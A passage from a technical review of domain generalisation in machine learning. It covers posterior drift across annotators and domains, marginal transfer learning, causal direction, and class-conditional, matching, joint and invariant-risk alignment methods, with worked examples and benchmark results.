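The gains of 1.6 to 17.5 points for known annotators show that people label the same texts differently in consistent ways, so posterior drift was present. The results for new annotators show that, without any of a person's labels, the models did not have enough information to predict how that new domain's posterior would differ.

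Recognising known annotators explains only part of the jump to 90.5%. Deng and colleagues' best model, which was larger than BERT, reached 69.8% on the sentiment task with the same annotators in training and test. Zhu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but another of their experiments helps narrow it down. They trained only a small classifier on fixed text features. Adding the profile raised accuracy by less than 1 point with a linear classifier, but by 23 or 30 points with a small neural network, depending on the text features.

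A linear classifier can learn only that some profiles go with higher or lower ratings overall. The neural network can learn how someone with a particular profile rates particular kinds of sentence, and it can also memorise individual labels. Copies of test examples in the training data would produce the same pattern, but this is less likely because the sentences have different origins. Testing on annotators held out of training would show how much of the gain carries over to new people.

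Other evidence suggests a much smaller gain from profiles. *iNews* (Hu and Collier, 2025) pairs people's emotional reactions to news with detailed profiles of those people. The profiles explained 15.2% of the variance in the reactions and improved zero-shot accuracy by up to 7%.

### The input marginal as a clue

Nobody has to collect a profile if the new domain's own inputs reveal how to label them. Blanchard and colleagues call their version of this idea marginal transfer learning. As in their original blood-cell method, the classifier takes both an input x and the input marginal P of its domain, which it estimates from unlabelled data. With labels coded as 1 and −1, it predicts the sign of

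f(P, x) = Σᵢ αᵢ · yᵢ · k_P(Pᵢ, P) · k_X(xᵢ, x).

The sum runs over the training examples, each with a label yᵢ, a learned weight αᵢ, and the marginal Pᵢ of the domain it came from. The kernel k_X measures how similar two inputs are, and k_P measures how similar two marginals are, for example by comparing their kernel mean embeddings. A training cell therefore has more influence on the prediction if it resembles the new cell and its patient's whole sample resembles the new patient's.

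If k_P is always 1, the method becomes pooled training. Complete alignment has this effect because it makes all the marginals identical. If k_P is 1 within a domain and 0 between domains, the method trains a separate classifier for each domain and has none for a new domain. Blanchard and colleagues also tried values between 0 and 1 for all pairs of different domains, but pooled training always did better on new domains. The method needs k_P to distinguish similar marginals from dissimilar ones.

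Alignment can erase the information that distinguishes one type of domain from another. Suppose there are two types. In both, half of the inputs are a, which has label 1 with probability 0.9 in the first type and 0.1 in the second. The other half are c in the first type and e in the second, and both c and e always have label 0. A classifier with access to the domain's unlabelled sample can identify the type by checking whether the sample contains c or e. It can then predict the more likely label for a in that type, so it errs only on 10% of the a's, for a total error of 5%.

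Now let g map c and e to the same feature value. The features are perfectly aligned, and a classifier that looks at one input at a time loses no accuracy, because c and e have the same label. But the sample no longer shows the type of domain. If the two types are equally common, the best rule now misclassifies half of the a's, and the total error rises from 5% to 25%.

Blanchard and colleagues demonstrated the method on artificial data in which each domain is an ellipse filled evenly with points. The long axis separates the two classes, and its angle varies at random within a 90-degree range. The ellipses all have the same centre, so the domains have the same input mean, but the angle can be inferred from the covariance. A classifier that uses the marginal can in principle make no errors. CORAL would penalise features that preserve the differences in covariance, which the classifier needs.

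The number of training domains ranged from 16 to 256, and the number of examples per domain from 8 to 256. The error of marginal transfer fell as either number grew, but pooled training reportedly never did better than random guessing. Based on the paper's description of the data, pooled training should have done somewhat better, because the long axis never tilts more than 45 degrees from the vertical, so a fixed vertical boundary is right more often than wrong in every domain.

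### When the marginal is informative

If the marginal P(X|D) determines the posterior P(Y|X, D), the best rule that uses the marginal does as well in almost every domain as the best rule made for that domain (Lemma 1 of Blanchard and colleagues). In the notation of Zhu and colleagues, R_DI then equals R_full.

This condition is plausible for blood cells, given how experts gate them, and for another application, identifying which of two small satellites sent a radio signal. Each launch is a domain, and the satellites' orbits affect both the distribution of the signals and the rule that separates them. On simulated data, with up to 40 launches for training and 10 for testing, marginal transfer had a much lower error than pooled training. It also outperformed pooled training on the Parkinson's voice recordings and, in nearly all settings, on blood samples from healthy donors.

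In the one-input example, the marginal is useless because it is the same in both domains. It would also be useless for annotators who receive random samples of sentences, since the sentences a person receives carry no information about how that person rates them. The marginal is unnecessary if the posterior is stable. Between these extremes, the marginal gives partial information, and the method can do no better than R_DI.

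Blanchard and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, the method's error approaches this lowest achievable error as the number of domains and the number of samples per domain grow. The method needs many domains because each one provides only a single example of how the marginal relates to the posterior.

Amazon reviews provide a realistic test on unseen domains. Zhu and colleagues treated each reviewer as a domain and predicted star ratings from the text. Two people may write similar reviews but give different ratings, and the hope is that a reviewer's other reviews show how that person rates products. The training set has 245,502 reviews from 1,252 reviewers, and the test set has 100,050 reviews from 1,334 other reviewers.

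The model received the review to be rated and 20 other reviews by the same person, without their ratings. Accuracy rose from 72.2% with pooled training to 73.4%. At the tenth percentile of reviewers, ranked by accuracy, it rose from 55.1% to 56.4%. The average gain of 1.2 points is close to the 1.1-point spread between runs of pooled training. But the unlabelled reviews also helped in all four comparisons with fixed text features, by 0.2 to 1.1 points, so the effect is probably real but small.

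CORAL scored 71.1% and pooled training 72.0% on the same dataset with a different language model. The results could mean that reviewers' posteriors differ only a little, or that 20 unlabelled reviews reveal little about the differences. A comparison with a model given some of each test reviewer's ratings would help to separate these explanations.

### How often do real posteriors drift?

This depends on the kind of data and on which inputs the dataset records. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) argues that changes in the inputs dominate in computer vision, because people label images consistently, while changes in the posterior are common in tabular data about people. Its experiments cover 7,650 shifts from one place to another, using three datasets on outcomes such as income and mobility.

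The paper attributes drift in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. Suppose the label depends on the recorded inputs x and on an unrecorded variable u. Then

P(y|x, d) = Σ_u P(u|x, d) · P(y|x, u).

P(y|x) can differ between domains even if P(y|x, u) is the same everywhere. For example, suppose that among people with the same age and education (x), 90% of those without caring duties (u) have a job, compared with 40% of those with them. If 20% of this group have caring duties in one region and 60% in another, the employment rates are 80% and 60%. The posterior therefore differs between the regions unless the dataset records caring duties.

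This is the same averaging that makes the posterior unstable when g merges inputs with different labels. Here the data collection has already merged them, so no choice of g can separate them, but adding the missing variable can. When annotators apply different standards, adding a variable helps only if it describes those standards.

To find out how much drift matters for a particular model, we can split its loss of accuracy into two parts. Let r₁(x) and r₂(x) be the probabilities that a fixed rule is wrong on input x in domains 1 and 2. Then

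error in 2 − error in 1 = Σₓ [P(x|2) − P(x|1)] · r₁(x) + Σₓ P(x|2) · [r₂(x) − r₁(x)].

The first sum is the effect of the change in inputs, and the second is that of the change in the posterior. If P(Y=1|a) in the earlier two-input example is 0.6 in domain 2 instead of 0.9, the rule "1 on a, 0 on b" is wrong 12% of the time in domain 1 and 0.3 · 40% + 0.7 · 20% = 26% of the time in domain 2. Of this 14-point increase, 5 points come from the change in inputs and 9 from the change in the posterior.

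However, the split depends on the order of the two changes. If we change the posterior first, while keeping the inputs of domain 1, the error rises by 0.8 · 30 = 24 points. Changing the inputs then lowers it by 10 points, because a, now the harder input, becomes less common. Both calculations are correct, so the share of a loss attributed to drift is meaningful only if we state which inputs were used for the comparison. The calculation also requires inputs that occur in both domains, since r₁(x) is undefined where domain 1 has no data.

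*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) splits a model's drop in performance into the parts attributed to input shift and posterior shift, and uses the split to choose a remedy. Its case studies use a classifier trained on census data to predict whether people are employed, and apply it to a different population. If input shift accounts for most of the drop, reweighting the existing data may be enough. If posterior shift accounts for most of it, the remedy may be to record a missing variable or collect new data from the target population.

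### Testing for drift in the training domains

If we have labels from several domains, we can apply the test described earlier for learned features to the raw inputs by checking whether knowing the domain improves predictions. In the one-input example, with ideal models and logarithmic loss, the domain would reduce the loss by 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Orlikowski and colleagues in effect ran this test when they compared classification scores using text alone with scores using text and an identification number for known annotators.

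A model given the domain's identity may fail to improve because it uses that information poorly. When Deng and colleagues attached the annotator's number to the text, BERT's accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 47.1% to 39.2%. The learned vectors raised accuracy to 64.6% on the same data, so the drop doesn't show that the annotator's identity is useless. A model can also improve for reasons unrelated to the domain, such as having more parameters. Repeating the comparison with shuffled domain labels shows how large an improvement to expect without drift.

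Neither result shows what will happen in a new domain. *Explanation Shift* (2023) cites theorems showing that it is impossible to predict how much a model's performance will degrade.

A few labels from the new domain can reveal a change as large as the one in the one-input example, where the error of "always 1" rises from 10% to 90%. If the rule's error were still 10%, it would get five or more of ten random examples wrong only about 0.2% of the time. Smaller changes take more labels to detect. We would need about 250 to detect a rise in error from 10% to 15% with 80% probability and a 5% chance of a false alarm. Such a rise indicates drift only if the inputs have not changed in a way that could explain it.

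## What can be aligned instead when the label causes the input?

Whether the posterior P(Y|X) stays the same when the input distribution changes depends partly on whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. If the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, P(X|Y) is usually more stable than P(Y|X). Several methods therefore align the features of each class separately across domains instead of aligning all the inputs together.

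### Causal direction and the stable posterior

In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) start from a cause C and an effect E. A mechanism produces E from C and independent noise, which gives a distribution P(E|C). They assume that this mechanism and the distribution of the cause, P(C), contain no information about each other, so a change in one is no reason to expect a change in the other.

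If X causes Y, the mechanism is P(Y|X), and a change in P(X) gives no reason to expect P(Y|X) to change. One example is predicting how cells splice genetic sequences. The sequences differ between species, but the splicing machinery may have stayed much the same through evolution.

If Y causes X, the mechanism is P(X|Y). For example, a person's intention to write a 7 produces an image of a 7. The input marginal is then

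P(x|d) = Σ_y P(y|d) · P(x|y, d),

so it can change only if the class proportions or the mechanism change, and either change usually alters the posterior as well. Suppose 80% of people with pneumonia cough, and 10% of everyone else. If 1% of people have pneumonia, 10.7% of people cough, and 7.5% of those who cough have pneumonia. If 20% have pneumonia, 24% of people cough, and 67% of those who cough have it. The mechanism is the same in both cases, but the input marginal and the posterior have changed together.

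By the same argument, more unlabelled inputs might improve an estimate of the posterior if Y causes X, but should not if X causes Y, because P(X) then contains no information about P(Y|X). Schölkopf and colleagues support this with a meta-analysis of published experiments on learning from partly labelled data. The argument would also explain why the input marginal was a useful clue for blood cells, since a cell's type plausibly causes its measurements.

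### Is alignment valid only when the input causes the label?

Zhou and colleagues conclude from this argument that aligning P(X) is valid only when X causes Y. The rule is a useful warning, but this causal direction is neither sufficient nor necessary for a stable posterior.

Knowing that the label causes the input is not enough, because Schölkopf and colleagues also assume that nothing unobserved affects both cause and effect. They cite work by Storkey on cases where P(C) and P(E|C) change together, including domains that correspond to different values of a common cause. In the employment example from the previous section, education may well affect whether people have a job, but the region also affects both education and caring duties.

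Selection can also change the posterior in the data without changing the mechanism that produces the labels. In the two-input example, suppose the inputs cause the labels, but one hospital records every case with label 1 and only a quarter of the cases with label 0. Among its records, the probability of label 1 rises from 0.9 to 0.97 on a and from 0.2 to 0.5 on b.

Nor does X have to be the cause. Suppose the inputs include both causes X_C and effects X_E of the label, such as smoking and a cough for lung disease. If the causes influence the effects only through the label,

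P(y|x_C, x_E) is proportional to P(y|x_C) · P(x_E|y).

P(x_C) does not appear on the right-hand side, so the posterior stays the same if only the distribution of the causes changes. *An Information-theoretical Approach to Semi-supervised Learning under Covariate-shift* (2022) uses this structure to generate its test data. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) adds the condition that the domain must not act directly on the effects. If one hospital's patients describe their coughs differently, P(x_E|y) changes, and the posterior usually changes too.

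The posterior can also be stable when the label causes the whole input, as with unambiguous pictures of cats and dogs.

Marginal alignment is not necessarily the right goal, even when the label posterior is stable. In *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, Wang and Veitch (2022) ask which kind of alignment fits each causal structure. They divide the input into a part that depends on nuisance factors, such as the lighting in a photograph of a retina, and a part that does not. The nuisance factors do not cause the label, but a hidden variable links the two, and the domains differ only in how that variable is distributed. Their Theorem 10 gives the condition that features Z must meet if they depend only on the nuisance-free part of the input.

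| Causal structure | Example | Condition on the features |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the input | retinal photographs of patients with an eye disease | P(Z\|Y, D) is the same in every domain |
| The input causes the label, and the hidden variable also affects the label | product reviews and whether readers find them helpful | P(Z\|D) is the same |
| The input contains causes and effects of the label | medical tests used to predict a disease | P(Y\|Z, D) is the same |

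Marginal alignment fits only the product-review case. Even there, the hidden variable can change how the features relate to the label, so there may be no single classifier that works well in every domain. In the medical-test case, which includes ordinary covariate shift, good features may be distributed differently in each domain. Forcing their distributions to match could remove useful information, and a learned g could also merge inputs with different labels.

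Causal direction can also be hard to establish. Schölkopf and colleagues treat the writer's intention as the cause of a digit's image, but an annotator chooses a photograph's label by looking at the image. Wang and Veitch think the label causes the input in most benchmark tasks.

### Aligning each class separately

Class-conditional alignment tries to make P(Z|Y, D) the same in every domain. In *Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Representations*, Li, Gong and colleagues (2018) proposed CIDG, a kernel method for this, as an alternative to DICA. They argue that the posterior is often unstable and give face recognition as an example. The person causes the image, each viewpoint is a domain, and every factor in Bayes' rule depends on the viewpoint. But the posterior can still be stable, because the changes in the factors can cancel, as they do if each photograph identifies one person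 with certainty.

CIDG computes a kernel mean embedding μ_{d,y} for each class y in each domain d, and penalises how far these embeddings lie from the class's average μ̄_y:

V_class = Σ_y (1/N) Σ_d ‖μ_{d,y} − μ̄_y‖².

This is DICA's distributional variance computed within each class and added up. Estimates for small classes are noisy, so Li and colleagues add a penalty on each domain's inputs as a whole, with all C classes weighted equally:

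V_balanced = (1/N) Σ_d ‖(1/C) Σ_y μ_{d,y} − (1/C) Σ_y μ̄_y‖².

V_balanced is never more than V_class/C, so it is automatically zero when every class is aligned. Its purpose is to make the estimate more reliable. CIDG then chooses the features that maximise

spread between classes / (γ · V_class + α · V_balanced + spread within classes),

where γ and α are weights. Like DICA, this leads to a generalised eigenvalue problem.

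Neither alignment penalty depends on how common each class is, so the training domains may have different class proportions. Zhou and colleagues say that class-conditional methods assume a fixed P(Y), but CIDG needs that assumption only for its guarantee in the new domain. If the distribution of features within each class stays the same there, and the class proportions match those of the merged training data, the joint distribution of features and labels also matches. If only the proportions differ, the posterior changes as it does under strict label shift. Li and colleagues expect this to matter little when the features predict the label well.

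One experiment compared CIDG with DICA on VLCS, which combines four image collections, using features from a pretrained network and a nearest-neighbour classifier. With one collection held out at a time, CIDG averaged 69.5% accuracy and DICA averaged 59.2%. Kernel principal component analysis, which uses neither labels nor domains, scored 62.9%, so the choice between marginal and class-conditional alignment doesn't explain all of DICA's deficit.

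The adversarial version, CDANN, gives the domain classifier the label as well as the features, so it must tell the domains apart within each class. CDANN reduces I(Z; D|Y), the information the features carry about the domain once the label is known, instead of the I(Z; D) that DANN reduces. In principle this also allows class proportions to differ between training domains, although Zhou and colleagues list the adversarial method among those that assume a fixed P(Y).

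Class-conditional alignment has not clearly done better than marginal alignment on image benchmarks. In the DomainBed results that Tan and colleagues compiled for five datasets, class-conditional CDANN averaged 62.0% accuracy, 0.6 points below marginal DANN and 2.2 below pooled training. In their own comparison on OfficeHome, which used a stronger pretrained network, accuracy was 79.9% with class-conditional alignment, 79.8% with marginal alignment and 79.6% with neither. These differences are within the reported error.

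In *Guidance Not Obstruction*, Cao and Chen (2024) object to both kinds of alignment. They plotted the features of four alignment methods on PACS and found that images of the same class still clustered separately by style. Such plots cannot measure how far apart the distributions are, but they suggest that the alignment was incomplete. Cao and Chen argue for keeping this variety and generating more, because alignment keeps only what the domains share. For example, a model that ignores colour loses an easy way to tell apples from plums.

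### A feature that is aligned within each class but fails

Mahajan, Tople and Sharma (2021), in *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching*, constructed an example where class-conditional alignment selects the wrong feature. The label is 1 if a stable quantity c is at least 0, and 0 otherwise. Instead of c, the learner observes x₁ = c + s and x₂ = s, where the shift s is fixed within each domain. The table gives the ranges over which c and x₁ are evenly spread.

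| Domain | Shift s | c, label 0 | c, label 1 | x₁, label 0 | x₁, label 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain 1 | 1 | −2 to 0 | 1 to 3 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| Training domain 2 | 2 | −3 to −1 | 0 to 2 | −1 to 1 | 2 to 4 |
| New domain | 0 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 |

Within each class, x₁ has the same distribution in both training domains. The rule "1 if x₁ is at least 1.5" also labels every training example correctly. In the new domain, it is right on every example with label 0, but on only a quarter of those with label 1. If the classes are equally common, its accuracy there is 62.5%. Any cut-off between 1 and 2 would fit the training data equally well, but accuracy in the new domain would fall from 75% to 50% as the cut-off rose.

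The difference x₁ − x₂ equals c, and a classifier that uses c is correct in all three domains. But the distribution of c within each class differs between the training domains, so a class-conditional penalty favours x₁ over c. The penalty is harmful here because x₁ and c both allow perfect accuracy in training.

Other kinds of alignment would not help. If each class is equally common in both training domains, x₁ also has the same joint distribution with the label in both, and therefore the same marginal distribution and posterior. The example depends on the change in c exactly cancelling the change in s. Such a coincidence would be less likely with more training domains, but an alignment penalty favours features for which it occurs.

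Wang and Veitch's theorem does not rule this out, because they assume that when the label causes the input, the stable part of the input has the same distribution within each class in every domain. Mahajan and colleagues let this distribution vary, as when people in different places write the same digit in different shapes. They prove a positive result for class-conditional alignment when it does not vary.

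The next experiment satisfied that condition, and class-conditional methods still failed. The data had two features. The first separated the classes with a single cut-off, but it had added noise on no examples in one training domain, 10% in the other and all of them in the test domain. The second placed the classes in alternating bands and was equally reliable in every domain. Pooled training reached 57.6% accuracy in the test domain. The alignment methods gave the following accuracies in per cent.

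| Distance | Marginal alignment | Class-conditional alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Domain classifier (DANN, CDANN) | 53.0 | 55.9 |
| MMD | 62.9 | 58.9 |
| CORAL | 63.1 | 64.7 |

Mahajan and colleagues suspect that the network learned the simpler, unreliable feature first and kept it because shifting that feature's distribution within each class could satisfy the penalty.

### Matching inputs that share a stable cause

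Their alternative is to compare individual inputs instead of distributions. They call inputs with the same stable features an object, such as photographs of one person from several viewpoints. A network should give all of these the same representation, which leads to the objective

prediction loss + λ · Σ distance between g(x) and g(x′),

where the sum runs over pairs of inputs from different domains that show the same object. Objects may be more common in some domains than in others, so this does not force the distributions of features to match.

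In the experiment with the two features, matching raised accuracy in the test domain to 77.8%. But Mahajan and colleagues matched inputs by their value on the banded feature, which in effect told the learner which feature was stable. The result shows that the constraint works when the pairs are right, but not that a learner could find those pairs.

MatchDG tries to find the pairs itself. It starts with random pairs of the same class from different domains and trains features that bring such pairs closer together than inputs of different classes. It then replaces each input's partner with its nearest neighbour of the same class in another domain, and repeats. Finally, it trains a classifier with the matching penalty. The method assumes that two inputs of the same class have more similar stable features than two inputs of different classes.

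Mahajan and colleagues trained on digits rotated by 30 and 45 degrees and tested on digits rotated by 0 and 90 degrees. Pooled training reached 59.7% accuracy, MatchDG 69.7% and matching with the true pairs 80.4%. On PACS, accuracy rose only from 85.7% to 86.1%. They also tested on chest X-rays from three sources, after shifting the images without pneumonia downwards in the training domains only. MatchDG raised accuracy from 55.1% to 58.2% on one source but lowered it from 60.9% to 59.0% on another.

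Data augmentation creates pairs that show the same object, such as an image and its recoloured copy, so no search is needed. Wang and Veitch prove, for all three of their causal structures, that requiring equal features for all copies recovers the best predictor that ignores the nuisance factors, provided the transformations cover every possible change in those factors and alter nothing else. Real transformations rarely meet this condition, and some change the label. For example, a recoloured bird may look like a different species.

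### Aligning features and labels together

Tan and colleagues tried to align the joint distribution of inputs and labels with an objective they call GMDG. It maps the input to features g(X) and the label to a representation h(Y), and aims to make the pair independent of the domain. The entropy of the pair, a measure of how spread out it is, factorises as

H(g(X), h(Y)|D) = H(h(Y)|D) + H(g(X)|h(Y), D).

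The labels therefore have their own term, and the features are compared given the label, as in class-conditional alignment. The objective is a weighted sum of four terms:

- Alignment reduces the difference between the domains' joint distributions of g(X) and h(Y).
- Prediction trains a classifier or regressor to recover Y from g(X), and also from h(Y).
- A prior keeps the features close to those of a frozen pretrained network.
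- A dependence penalty reduces H(g(X)) − H(g(X)|h(Y)).

The label mapping h is meant for tasks such as estimating the depth of every pixel or dividing an image into regions. A depth map can reflect its domain because distances in a home differ from those in an office. Depth values are also continuous, so a method cannot group examples by class. The mapping can discard domain-specific traits of the labels, and it gives labels and features the same number of dimensions, which the dependence penalty requires. In classification, h usually keeps all the information in the label, and Tan and colleagues expect it to bring no benefit.

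Mapping the labels does not remove the conflict over class proportions. If g(X) and h(Y) have the same joint distribution in every domain, then g(X) also has the same distribution in every domain, and unequal class proportions still force errors. GMDG may avoid these errors in practice because its alignment is incomplete. Its implemented loss models each domain as a Gaussian, pulls the means together and favours small variances, but does not directly compare the domains' covariances.

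The dependence penalty is also hard to justify by Tan and colleagues' causal argument. They want to suppress a path from the labels to the features because labels are unavailable at prediction time. But they penalise the mutual information between g(X) and h(Y), which is the same in both directions. It is zero only when the features contain no information about the mapped labels, so the penalty works against prediction and probably acts as a general regulariser.

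In the 2024 experiments, Tan and colleagues split indoor scenes into schools, offices, homes and commercial spaces, and estimated depth in whichever type they held out. The average relative error fell from 14.60% for the base method to 13.27% with all of GMDG. The pretrained prior accounted for 0.69 percentage points of the drop, alignment for 0.17 and the dependence penalty for 0.47. They also tested dividing street scenes into regions, training on computer-generated images and testing on three sets of real ones. The average overlap with the correct regions rose from 36.8% with an earlier method to 37.7%.

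The pattern was similar for classification. On OfficeHome, most of the gain came from the prior, which keeps the network close to a good pretrained one. The prior raised accuracy from 79.6% to 84.0%, and the alignment and dependence terms together raised it to 84.7%.

Nguyen, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Covariate-Alignment and Concept-Alignment*, pursue a similar goal by penalising differences across domains in both the marginal distribution of the features and the label posteriors given those features. They justify this with a bound that has the same three-term form as Zhao and colleagues' bound. Here too, both penalties can be zero only if the class proportions are equal across domains.

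### Invariant risk minimisation

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) aims to learn features for which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. This is slightly weaker than requiring a stable P(Y|Z, D), since only the best prediction has to stay the same. IRM allows the marginal distribution of the features to vary between domains, which suits covariate shift.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is less suitable when the label causes the input, because the best classifier usually differs between domains if their class proportions differ, even on ideal features. Wang and Veitch show that weighting the classes to a common set of proportions restores the connection between IRM and good features. They add that researchers often do this without reporting it, although it changes the causal structure that the method assumes. In their experiment on a simplified version of Colored MNIST,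 IRM failed once the class proportions varied.

Mahajan and colleagues also found that ordinary training can make the IRM penalty vanish. A network that labels every training example correctly has almost no loss in any domain, so the penalty no longer distinguishes stable features from unstable ones. Their matching penalty remained above zero in the same situation. IRM averaged 61.6% in the DomainBed results compiled by Tan and colleagues, 2.6 points below pooled training.

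### Choosing the condition from the data

The appropriate condition depends on a causal structure that researchers often do not know. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, therefore let the training data choose among the three conditions in Wang and Veitch's theorem. Their method, SaCRL, measures how badly the features violate each condition and gives condition k the weight

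exp(−β · V_k) / Σ_j exp(−β · V_j),

where V_k is the size of the violation. With violations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 and β = 10, the weights are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Training then mostly enforces the condition that is easiest to satisfy while still predicting the labels. Behnam and Wang raise β during training, so that the choice becomes firmer as the features improve.

On five semi-synthetic datasets with a known causal structure, SaCRL identified the right structure in 75 to 95% of runs. Results on PACS were less clear. SaCRL selected class-conditional alignment when art paintings or sketches were held out, and a stable posterior when photographs or cartoons were. Statistical tests rejected all three conditions for every held-out style, so each selected condition was only the closest fit.

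With a frozen pretrained network, the average accuracies in per cent were:

| Method | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled training | 62.2 | 74.3 | 56.5 |
| IRM | 62.2 | 74.5 | 56.1 |
| CIRCE, a class-conditional method | 61.4 | 72.8 | 56.1 |
| SaCRL | 64.3 | 78.7 | 59.6 |

The methods that enforce one fixed condition did no better than pooled training, apart from a 0.2-point gain for IRM on VLCS. SaCRL did better on all three datasets, but Behnam and Wang chose its penalty weight using accuracy in the test domain. SaCRL also gives extra weight to the training domains with the highest loss, so its gains may not come from choosing the right condition. When Behnam and Wang trained the whole network with photographs held out, SaCRL scored 95.0% and pooled training 95.1%.

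Their result on Colored MNIST is also weaker than it looks. A digit's colour predicts its label in training, but this relation reverses in the test domain. SaCRL scored 45.2% there, compared with 27.2% for pooled training, but random guessing between the two labels would score about 50%. CIRCE, which enforces the condition that Behnam and Wang consider correct for this dataset, scored only 10.3%.

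The table compares the conditions that each approach needs in the new domain.

| Approach | What it aligns | What must be stable | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal alignment | P(Z\|D) | P(Y\|Z, D) | different class proportions; features that merge inputs with different labels |
| Class-conditional alignment | P(Z\|Y, D) | the features of each class, and the class proportions if the posterior is to stay the same | a stable feature whose distribution within a class changes |
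| Matching | the features of inputs that show the same object | the relation between the stable features and the label | wrong pairs; transformations that change the label |
| Joint alignment | P(Z, Y\|D), or P(Z, h(Y)\|D) in GMDG | the features of each class and the class proportions | different class proportions; changes that cancel only in the training domains |
| IRM | the best classifier on Z | the best prediction for each feature value | changing class proportions when the label causes the input; a training error of zero |
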